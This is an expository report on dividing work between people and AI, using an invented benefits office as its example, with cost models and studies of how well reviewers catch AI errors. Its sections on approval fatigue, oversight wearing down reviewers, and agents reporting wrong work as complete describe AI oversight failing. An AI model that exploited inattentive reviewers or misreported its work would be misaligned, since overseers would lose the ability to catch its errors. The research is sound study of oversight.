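Averages across experiments can't identify which steps of a particular job suit the AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks down the work that the company's researchers hand to its coding agents. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. The rates for individual types of task, including two that appear in the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), were much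 further apart:

| Type of task | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

A manager who treated "training runs" as one task would miss the gap between 79% and 35%. Broader groupings hide similar gaps. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

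These are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they mostly hand over tasks they expect agents to complete, the rates overstate how well agents could do across all the work. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may also explain some of the improvement since March.

Wang and colleagues suggest sorting steps by how easily a computer program could do them. Cleaning a spreadsheet is easy to program, but reading a crumpled receipt is not. In one of their demonstrations, an agent failed a data analysis because it couldn't navigate to the right files. Once a person had collected the files, the agent finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This was a single demonstration, but the handover took little effort, and someone looking only at the failure rate for the whole task would not have known that handing over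 one step could fix it.

### When a pair beats either one alone

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, give a formula for the choice between person, AI and pair. It needs four quantities:

- a is the AI's accuracy on the task.
- h is the person's accuracy without help.
- u is the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts a correct suggestion.
- w is the chance that a person who would have been right gives way to a wrong suggestion.

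The accuracy of the pair is then

pair = a × [h + u(1 − h)] + (1 − a) × h(1 − w)

The first part covers the cases that the AI gets right, where the person is either right already or accepts the correction. The second part covers the cases that the AI gets wrong, where the person has to be right and hold firm. To compare the two partners, Fügener and colleagues divide the AI's odds of being right by the person's:

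R = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]

The pair beats the person alone when R is above w ÷ u. The AI alone beats the pair when R is above (1 − w) ÷ (1 − u).

Suppose caseworkers are right 80% of the time. They accept 70% of the AI's correct suggestions when they would otherwise be wrong, and 30% of its wrong suggestions when they would otherwise be right. They should then work alone if the AI is less than 63% accurate, and leave the task to the AI if it is more than 90% accurate. Between those figures, caseworkers and the AI do best together. For example, if the AI is also 80% accurate, together they are right 86.4% of the time.

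The range in which the pair outperforms either partner alone depends on staff telling good suggestions from bad ones. If they accept both equally often, u equals w, both thresholds become 1, and the range disappears. The more accurate partner should then do the task alone. The next section covers how well people make this distinction.

The formula also assumes that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently on a given task. In the benefits office, both read the same file, so a misleading statement from an employer could fool both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap, and assumes that people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it comes from information they already have. If people allowed for the overlap perfectly, they would always improve on the AI's work. When they don't, there is a level of AI ability beyond which the AI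 does better without them. Where the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person. This is a reason to give caseworkers the steps that bring in new information, such as phoning the employer, before asking them to reread what the AI has read.

Fügener and colleagues tested their framework by simulation, with data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories. An image-recognition program got 77 of the images right. The simulation then chose the best arrangement for each image from the AI's own certainty, with as many people available as there were images:

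| Arrangement | Gain over one person per image, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI does every image | 8.89 |
| One person with AI advice does every image | 11.71 |
| Framework chooses image by image | 19.51 |

The framework gave the 64 easiest images to the AI alone, 16 to a person with AI advice, and the 20 hardest to people without AI. It used the time saved on the easy images to put several people on each hard one. Nearly all of the gain came from moving images between people and the AI and from reassigning the freed staff. Giving people AI advice did not add to the gain (−0.39 points).

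In a third version of the experiment, people could also see how certain the AI was. They followed less of its wrong advice but also slightly less of its right advice, and their accuracy hardly changed. The certainty score was therefore useful for deciding who got an image, but not for helping people judge it.

The best arrangement also depended on how good the AI was. Where the AI was weaker than the people, results were 8.20 points worse with the AI alone and 6.82 points better with the framework. Where it was stronger, the AI alone improved results by 25.94 points, slightly more than the framework did. An office that installed a much better model could find that mixing people and AI no longer did better than using the AI alone.

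The framework was simulated but never tested with real teams. Fügener and colleagues estimated how people perform from the same images and participants they used in the simulation, which tends to make the results look better than they should. Sorting images is also far simpler than deciding claims, and the method needs a certainty score that tracks accuracy. Yorke's experiment showed how easily a change of prompt can make such a score unreliable.

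### What each arrangement costs

Accuracy is only part of the decision, because staff time costs money and so do errors. The following numbers are invented. A caseworker deciding a claim unaided costs $18, made up of $12 for time and $6 for errors (2% of decisions are wrong, at $300 each). The AI costs $0.50 a claim. Review costs another $4 and catches 60% of the AI's errors. If p is the AI's error rate, the cost per claim is:

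- staff alone: 18
- AI alone: 0.5 + 300p
- AI plus review: 4.5 + 120p

The 120 is the 40% of errors that escape review multiplied by $300.

| AI's error rate | AI alone | AI plus review | Staff alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.50 | $5.70 | $18 | AI alone |
| 2% | $6.50 | $6.90 | $18 | AI alone |
| 5% | $15.50 | $10.50 | $18 | AI plus review |
| 10% | $30.50 | $16.50 | $18 | AI plus review |
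| 15% | $45.50 | $22.50 | $18 | Staff alone |

The AI alone is cheapest until its error rate reaches about 2.2%, where the $4 review cost equals the cost of the errors review would catch (0.6 × 300 × 0.022). Adding review is then cheapest until about 11%, where the errors it misses make it as expensive as staff working unaided. At the 10% error rate that Nevada's contract allowed, review would save this office only $1.50 a claim compared with unaided staff.

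The right allocation therefore changes when p changes, even if the staff and the rules stay the same. If a new version of the AI raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, an office that had stopped reviewing would pay $12.50 a claim when it could pay $9.30. If a recession brought harder claims and raised the rate from 10% to 15%, the AI would cost more than it saved.

The share of errors that reviewers catch matters just as much. If they caught only 40%, review would be the cheapest option only when the AI's error rate was between 3.3% and 7.5%. If they caught less than about 23%, it would always be cheaper for the office either to trust the AI without review or not to use it.

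An office has to estimate p, the AI's error rate, from a sample. If it checks 200 AI decisions and finds 4 wrong, its estimate is 2%, which favours letting the AI decide alone. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 5%, and at 5% dropping review would cost an extra $5 a claim. Near a threshold, the cautious choice is to keep reviewing until the sample is larger. However, Fügener and colleagues argue that automating more tasks is worthwhile when freed staff have other valuable work to do.

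Working without AI can also become more expensive. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which experienced doctors found growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. This may mean that the doctors lost some of their skill, but the study had only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after weren't fully comparable. If skills do fade, the caseworker will no longer cost $18 when the AI gets worse, and an office may need to handle some claims without AI so that its staff stay in practice.

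### Stakes, reversibility and phase

Using one error rate and one cost per error for every claim hides large differences between them. Suppose a wrongly granted claim costs $100, because the office can recover some of the money, and a wrongly refused one costs $600, because someone may miss the rent while waiting for an appeal. With the other numbers unchanged, reviewing grants pays when the AI's error rate is between about 7% and 24%, and reviewing refusals pays when it is between about 1% and 8%. At a 5% error rate, the office would let the AI's grants go out without review and would review its refusals. At 10%, it would review the grants and give the refusals back to staff.

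The result depends on whose losses the office counts. An applicant's missed rent payment doesn't appear in the office's budget, so an office that counted only its own costs would underestimate the harm of wrong refusals and review too few refusals.

Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks by risk and complexity. They would let AI work with little oversight on simple, low-risk tasks whose errors are easy to reverse, and require close human oversight where errors could do serious harm. For tasks that are both risky and complex, they want a person to lead while the AI criticises the person's reasoning. They base this scheme on earlier studies and haven't tested it as a whole. One of those studies, by Dai and Singh, concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients and give a second opinion on high-risk ones, but that doctors did better without it for some patients in the middle, where uncertainty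 is highest. This seems to conflict with Afroogh and colleagues' claim that there is no justification for people working entirely without AI.

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division to loans. The AI analyses the data and scores the risk, while loan officers decide borderline applications and explain decisions to customers. They also recommend sending a case to a person when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, and requiring two-party agreement for critical actions. The benefits office could copy this, but a confidence threshold will not catch the AI's worst errors if the AI is confident in them.

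Mistakes become harder to undo as a claim moves through the office. Until the letter goes out, a caseworker can easily discard a bad question or draft, so the AI can have a lot of freedom at steps 2 and 4. After step 7, only an appeal or the quality team can undo the decision. How many checks to put before that point, and where, is a separate problem that depends on how much checking staff can sustain.

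The division of work can also change within a single claim. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and concluded that teams work best when people can adjust how much they delegate from one phase to the next. They did not grade the quality of the studies, many of which took place in games and simulations. On this advice, the office would let the AI draft a claim while the two accounts agree, and pass it to a caseworker once the employer disputes why the job ended. The caseworker would need the whole file and the AI's earlier questions, because a draft alone would not show what the AI had failed to ask.

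## How well do people catch errors in AI work?

In the cost example for the benefits office, caseworkers caught 60% of the AI's errors. In four recent experiments, people caught only 14% to 54%. Research on automation, much of it older than language models, offers several reasons.

### Why checking is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the AI's draft says that a claimant quit without good reason, but the file contains a doctor's letter advising them to leave the job. A caseworker with automation bias signs the draft anyway. Psychologists also use the term when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Michigan's food-aid staff, for example, could stop looking for mistakes in cases where the AI finds none.

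People's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the AI is right. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on how organisations keep the ability to work without AI, cites a 2023 radiology experiment in which inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI suggested the right one and 19.8% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree more often with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, a caseworker who reads the AI's draft before the case file starts from the draft's conclusion.

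People who only watch a process also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening in it and why. A caseworker who interviews the claimant learns which facts the employer disputes and which documents are missing, while one who receives a finished draft has to work this out from the file. Mitchell and colleagues report that software developers who supervise AI agents become distant from the code they review and find even simple problems hard to fix.

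Skill loss takes longer to develop. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the difficult cases. The colonoscopy study may be an example, since doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before.

*The Institutional Window* expresses the problem as a formula. Let h be the share of cases that a person really works through, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people gain skill from dealing with the AI's failures, and γ the rate at which skill fades in the other cases. Skill doesn't decline as long as φπh is at least γ(1 − h), so the smallest share that preserves it is

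h(min) = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

With invented values of φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, a person would have to work through 33% of cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, 71% when it fails on 2%, and 91% when it fails on 0.5%. The person's share rises as the AI becomes more reliable, which the paper calls the reliability paradox. For radiology, the paper estimates that share at more than nine cases in ten.

These high figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct output taught them a tenth as much as dealing with a failure, the three shares would be 21%, 30% and 32%. The required share would still rise as the AI improved, but much less steeply.

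Inspectors also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for target objects, a task similar to airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

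This makes a more accurate AI harder to check, but it doesn't necessarily make the final results worse. If caseworkers missed errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, an AI that was wrong 10% of the time would lead to 16 wrong letters in every 1,000, and one that was wrong 1% of the time would lead to 3. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 5%, caseworkers who used to catch 70% of the errors would have to catch fewer than 40% before the office sent out more wrong letters. The caseworkers would contribute less, though, because they would find far fewer errors in the same number of drafts.

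### Silent errors in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills build six small features with an AI coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two more, the code had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the other two, the code had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

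Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%). The rate varied widely between tasks, so a different set of defects could have given a very different average. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room, and only 1 of 12 fixed it.

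Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that difference may be time spent fixing the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each task:

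| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk. Almost everyone did some checking, but in 23 tasks the checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, a useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. In five tasks, participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

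Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, offices can't rely on one visible failure to keep staff alert for long.

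### Long records of an agent's work

People can run the code an AI writes, but when an agent searches the web for an answer, they often have to judge the answer from a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent operates a web browser and the person can read its steps, see screenshots and take over.

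In the first experiment, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

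The second experiment compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows a sensible plan but not the small mistake made in carrying it out.

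The researchers then built a fuller version of the checklist and compared it with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The reported averages imply that participants spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

With the new display, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that confidence rose because the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported as complete, even when the agent was wrong.

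### Experts checking an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people with more relevant expertise. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's rating and reasons for each, said how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some ratings had been changed.

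The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers could verify, and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and only 55% of the largest, which were four points off. They caught 51% of the errors that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

The experts seldom acted on errors they noticed. They changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating. Keeping their first rating was often the right response to a wrong suggestion, so a low rate of change isn't a failure in itself. But if a workflow sends out the AI's version unless someone corrects it, an error that a reviewer disagreed with but didn't correct would still go out.

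Unlike many reviewers, the experts recorded their own ratings before seeing the AI's. This should have reduced anchoring, so reviewers who see the AI's answer first may do worse. The AI also caught mistakes that the experts missed. For example, all 12 accepted a biology video that put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, but the AI flagged it.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the AI improves. Suppose caseworkers performed like these experts, catching 44% of wrong drafts and objecting to 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 drafts:

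| AI's error rate | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts objected to | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 80 | 52% |
| 5% | 22 | 95 | 19% |
| 1% | 4 | 99 | 4% |

When the AI's error rate is 1%, a caseworker who objects to a draft is nearly always mistaken. Caseworkers who learn this may reasonably object less often, and then they catch fewer of the remaining errors.

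### Approval fatigue

Some reviewers approve many small actions instead of checking one finished piece of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that over time the requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

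By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Many had also found ways to avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

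To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

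Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people protecting their own projects might be more careful. Testers who had clicked through 50 requests by the time of the swap may have been less careful from the start, which could also explain the decline over a session. Anthropic doesn't state whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

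The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | What people checked | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third experiment | Answers to web research questions | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Dong and colleagues | Ratings of teaching videos | About a quarter of the ratings | 44% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with silent defects | A third of the tasks | 39% |
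| Anthropic | Commands awaiting approval | One request per session | 14% |

People did worst where errors were rarest, as Wolfe's experiment would predict. But the studies differed in many other ways, including how long people spent on each item, so we can't conclude from the table that rarity was the cause. In all four studies, the researchers made or chose the errors. At the invented costs for the benefits office, review with a 14% catch rate would never be worth paying for.

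### Do experienced users pay less attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

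These figures could show that attention fades as users see the agent succeed many times, until they stop reading its requests and finally switch them off. The drop in catch rates over a session fits this explanation. So do interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users, one of whom said they checked less once the AI was "doing a good job".

Anthropic favours the view that experienced users supervise differently. Instead of approving each step, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which they may be better at recognising. Anthropic says effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. The Decoder is more sceptical, observing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

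The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it seems. Users who approve every step can reject a bad one before it happens, so they should interrupt more once they stop approving each step, even if they aren't paying closer attention. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they would be supplying information or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

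The switch to automatic approval doesn't prove that attention fades either. The default settings required approval for every action, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes new and experienced users catch, which these figures don't include. The closest evidence is the coding experiment, where programming skill helped people find silent defects but experience with AI agents didn't.

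### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can test every sequence in advance, and a person has to judge some actions while the agent is working. That person is usually also trying to do their own job, and the agent produces more than they can read, so they start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over months they get less practice at the underlying work, which leaves them less able to step in when it matters most.

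The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce systems whose mistakes are even harder to see.

The experiments show that people miss errors and rely on weak checks, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The evidence that skills decline over months is weaker. It comes largely from self-reports and small studies, often of people using AI to do a task, which isn't quite the same as overseeing it.

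Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to AI, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that AI is changing faster than people can adjust. The coding experiment gives the objection some support. Participants saw their results after three tasks and then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. But some had begun to suspect a trap, and participants' confidence still didn't match their performance. Ordinary work rarely gives such quick feedback. In the benefits office, a caseworker may learn of a mistake weeks later, through an appeal, or never.

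The paper partly accepts the objection that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem, but argues that explanations only help people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them. The third experiment with Magentic-UI supports this argument, since a better display saved time without helping people spot more wrong answers. However, the experiment tested only one design on 12 people, and other designs may do better.

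The last objection is that better-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper argues that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, that some failures are unavoidable in systems that must suit many different users, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. As the cost example showed, though, an office can stop reviewing some of an AI's work even if the AI isn't perfect. The case for keeping people involved is strongest where an error would be serious and a reviewer has a good chance of catching it.

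Their remedies include having people record their own view before they see the AI's and regularly do some of the work without AI. They acknowledge that early evidence suggests people dislike systems that make them think harder in this way.

### Why attention costs more as the AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, explain the problem through incentives instead of psychology. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their "human-AI contracting paradox" is that an organisation must pay people more to check an AI carefully as the AI becomes more reliable.

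Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version. The AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), so the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can't see effort and pays a bonus R for each correct output. Because effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, a reviewer who weighs the bonus against the cost of effort, c(e), works up to the point where

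R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) and c′(e) are the extra chance of a correction and the extra cost that come from a little more effort. To get a given level of effort, the employer therefore has to pay

R = c′(e) ÷ [p × q′(e)]

As p approaches zero, the bonus grows without limit.

Suppose that q(e) = e and that effort costs a caseworker the equivalent of $2 × e² per claim. Catching 70% of errors then takes 98 cents' worth of effort, and the required bonus is $2.80 ÷ p. If each wrong letter costs $300, the figures are:

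| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct decision | Value of errors caught, per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $28 | $21.00 |
| 1% | $280 | $2.10 |
| 0.1% | $2,800 | $0.21 |

At a 1% error rate, careful checking is worth $2.10 and costs 98 cents of effort, but no office could pay the $280 a claim needed to get it. At a 0.1% error rate, checking isn't worth the effort.

Paying only for a random sample of decisions doesn't help, because the bonus for each sampled decision has to be larger. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules, such as rewarding a reviewer's overall accuracy, may slow the growth in required pay but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy. They suggest planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, which gives reviewers a reason to check however rarely the AI fails.

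The result depends on two assumptions that don't fit every workplace. The model doesn't let the employer fine reviewers for the errors they miss. It also assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and care only about pay and effort. This may describe online workers who label images for a fee better than it describes caseworkers, who may care about claimants or fear blame for a wrong decision. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes from theory, not from measuring real reviewers. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) relaxes part of the second assumption by modelling workers who misjudge how capable the AI is. Whether a better AI then improves the joint result depends on how that misjudgement changes their effort.

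Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a rational manager might respond: delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps staff alert. The last makes sense only if the extra attention catches more errors than the weaker system adds. Bastani and Cachon's work also points to an option that doesn't require worse AI. Managers could choose systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that caseworkers know which drafts to read closely.

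## Where should checks go, and how much checking can staff sustain?

Staff can read only so much carefully, so an office has to decide where they should do it. Engineers and hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this. A team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

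Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied the method to AI software that plans radiotherapy. They asked language models for failures that earlier expert analyses had missed, kept 79 of the 190 suggestions, and scored them as a team of experts. The three highest-scoring failures all concerned the people using the software. Staff might skip the quality checks because they assume the software has done them (8 × 5 × 9 = 360), they might each assume that a colleague is checking (8 × 4 × 8 = 256), or the hospital might never have told anyone to check the AI's outlines on the scan (6 × 4 × 8 = 192). Users at two South African centres found these risks plausible but said their own division of duties made them unlikely. The models' scores for the 79 failures averaged 110, against 36 from the experts, so the models were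 better at suggesting failures than at scoring them.

Two rows for the benefits office might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure at step 4 | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk number | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft refuses a claim and leaves out a doctor's note that supports it | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 | A caseworker reads the evidence in the file before signing |
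| The draft reaches the right decision but cites a repealed rule | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 | Conventional software looks up every cited rule |

The missing note scores high partly because a fluent draft gives no sign that anything is missing, and because a wrong refusal is hard to reverse once the letter goes out at step 7. So the check belongs between steps 4 and 7, as an earlier check can't catch an error made in drafting.

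Multiplying scores can mislead. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 4 gets 72, and so does one with scores of 2, 9 and 4, although only one of them could cost somebody their home. *The Basics of Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (VA National Center for Patient Safety, 2001), written for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, replaces the multiplication with a table and a few questions. The team reads a hazard score from 1 to 16 off a table of severity and probability. It acts if the score is at least 8, or if a failure at that step would make the whole process fail. It can leave the step alone if an effective control already exists or if staff could hardly miss the failure. The guide also advises teams to put controls as early as feasible and to make one person, identified by job title, responsible for each action. That last rule directly addresses the failures Nair and colleagues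 ranked highest.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the office's AI drafts 1,000 decisions a day and a caseworker takes three minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 50 staff hours. If nobody can read closely for more than six hours a day, the office needs more than eight people who do nothing else. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, 20 wrong decisions still get through each day.

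A second check of every draft doubles the hours, but its value depends on which errors it finds:

| Checking | Staff hours | Extra errors caught | Errors that escape | Hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Add a checker who catches 60% of the remaining errors | 100 | 12 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Add a checker who catches 20% of the remaining errors | 100 | 4 | 16 | 12.5 |

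The 60% figure applies when the two checkers miss errors independently, and the 20% figure when they tend to miss the same errors, for example because they had the same training or rely on the same misleading summary of the file. An office that wrongly assumed independence would expect to send 8 wrong letters a day but would actually send 16.

Hospitals have long used second checks, some of which add little. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks in one study, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where second checks had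 become a way to collect the required signature, because staff lacked time and were often rechecking a familiar drug for a familiar patient.

Time pressure also weakens individual checks. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, which were weaker on average.

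If the office has only 25 hours for its 1,000 drafts, it can check every draft for a minute and a half or half of the drafts for three minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that helps with this choice. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V ÷ κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If three minutes finds 60% of errors, κ is about 3.3 minutes, and a minute and a half finds 37%. Quick checks of everything would then catch 18 of the 50 errors, while full checks of a random half would catch 15. The order reverses if each check begins with a minute of opening the file and finding the right page. The quick check then has only half a minute of searching left and catches about 10 errors, so an office should time its reviewers before it spreads them thinly.

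### Choosing which outputs to review

An office that can't review everything needs a rule for choosing which drafts to review. The next table compares several such rules for the same 1,000 drafts, supposing that 300 are refusals, that errors are equally common in refusals and grants, and that caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they read.

| Rule | Staff hours | Errors that escape | Of these, wrong refusals |
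|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| Review every refusal | 15 | 41 | 6 |
| Review a random tenth | 5 | 47 | 14 |
| Review the 200 drafts with the lowest confidence scores, if they contain 80% of the errors | 10 | 26 | 8 |
| The same, if the scores carry no information | 10 | 44 | 13 |

Choosing which decisions to review by their stakes and reversibility protects claimants from wrong refusals as well as full review does, in less than a third of the hours. At the earlier invented costs ($100 for a wrong grant and $4 for a review), not reviewing grants lets through 21 more wrong ones, which cost $2,100, but saves $2,800 of staff time. The rule uses only the AI's decision, so it still works when the provider changes the model, though the balance of costs may shift.

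Routing by confidence could bring larger gains but is more fragile. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small open model answer more than 10,000 test questions, nearly all about a passage of text, and it got 81% right. They then compared ways of scoring each answer by how many answers could skip review if the skipped ones had to be 95% accurate. The best method, a small classifier trained on graded answers to read the model's internal state, let 62% skip review. Of the answers left for reviewers, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

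When the model's own confidence scores were used to decide which answers needed review, no answer could skip it, even at a target of 90%. The scores took only eight different values, mostly close to the model's average accuracy. They were well calibrated but nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A larger model might produce more useful scores.

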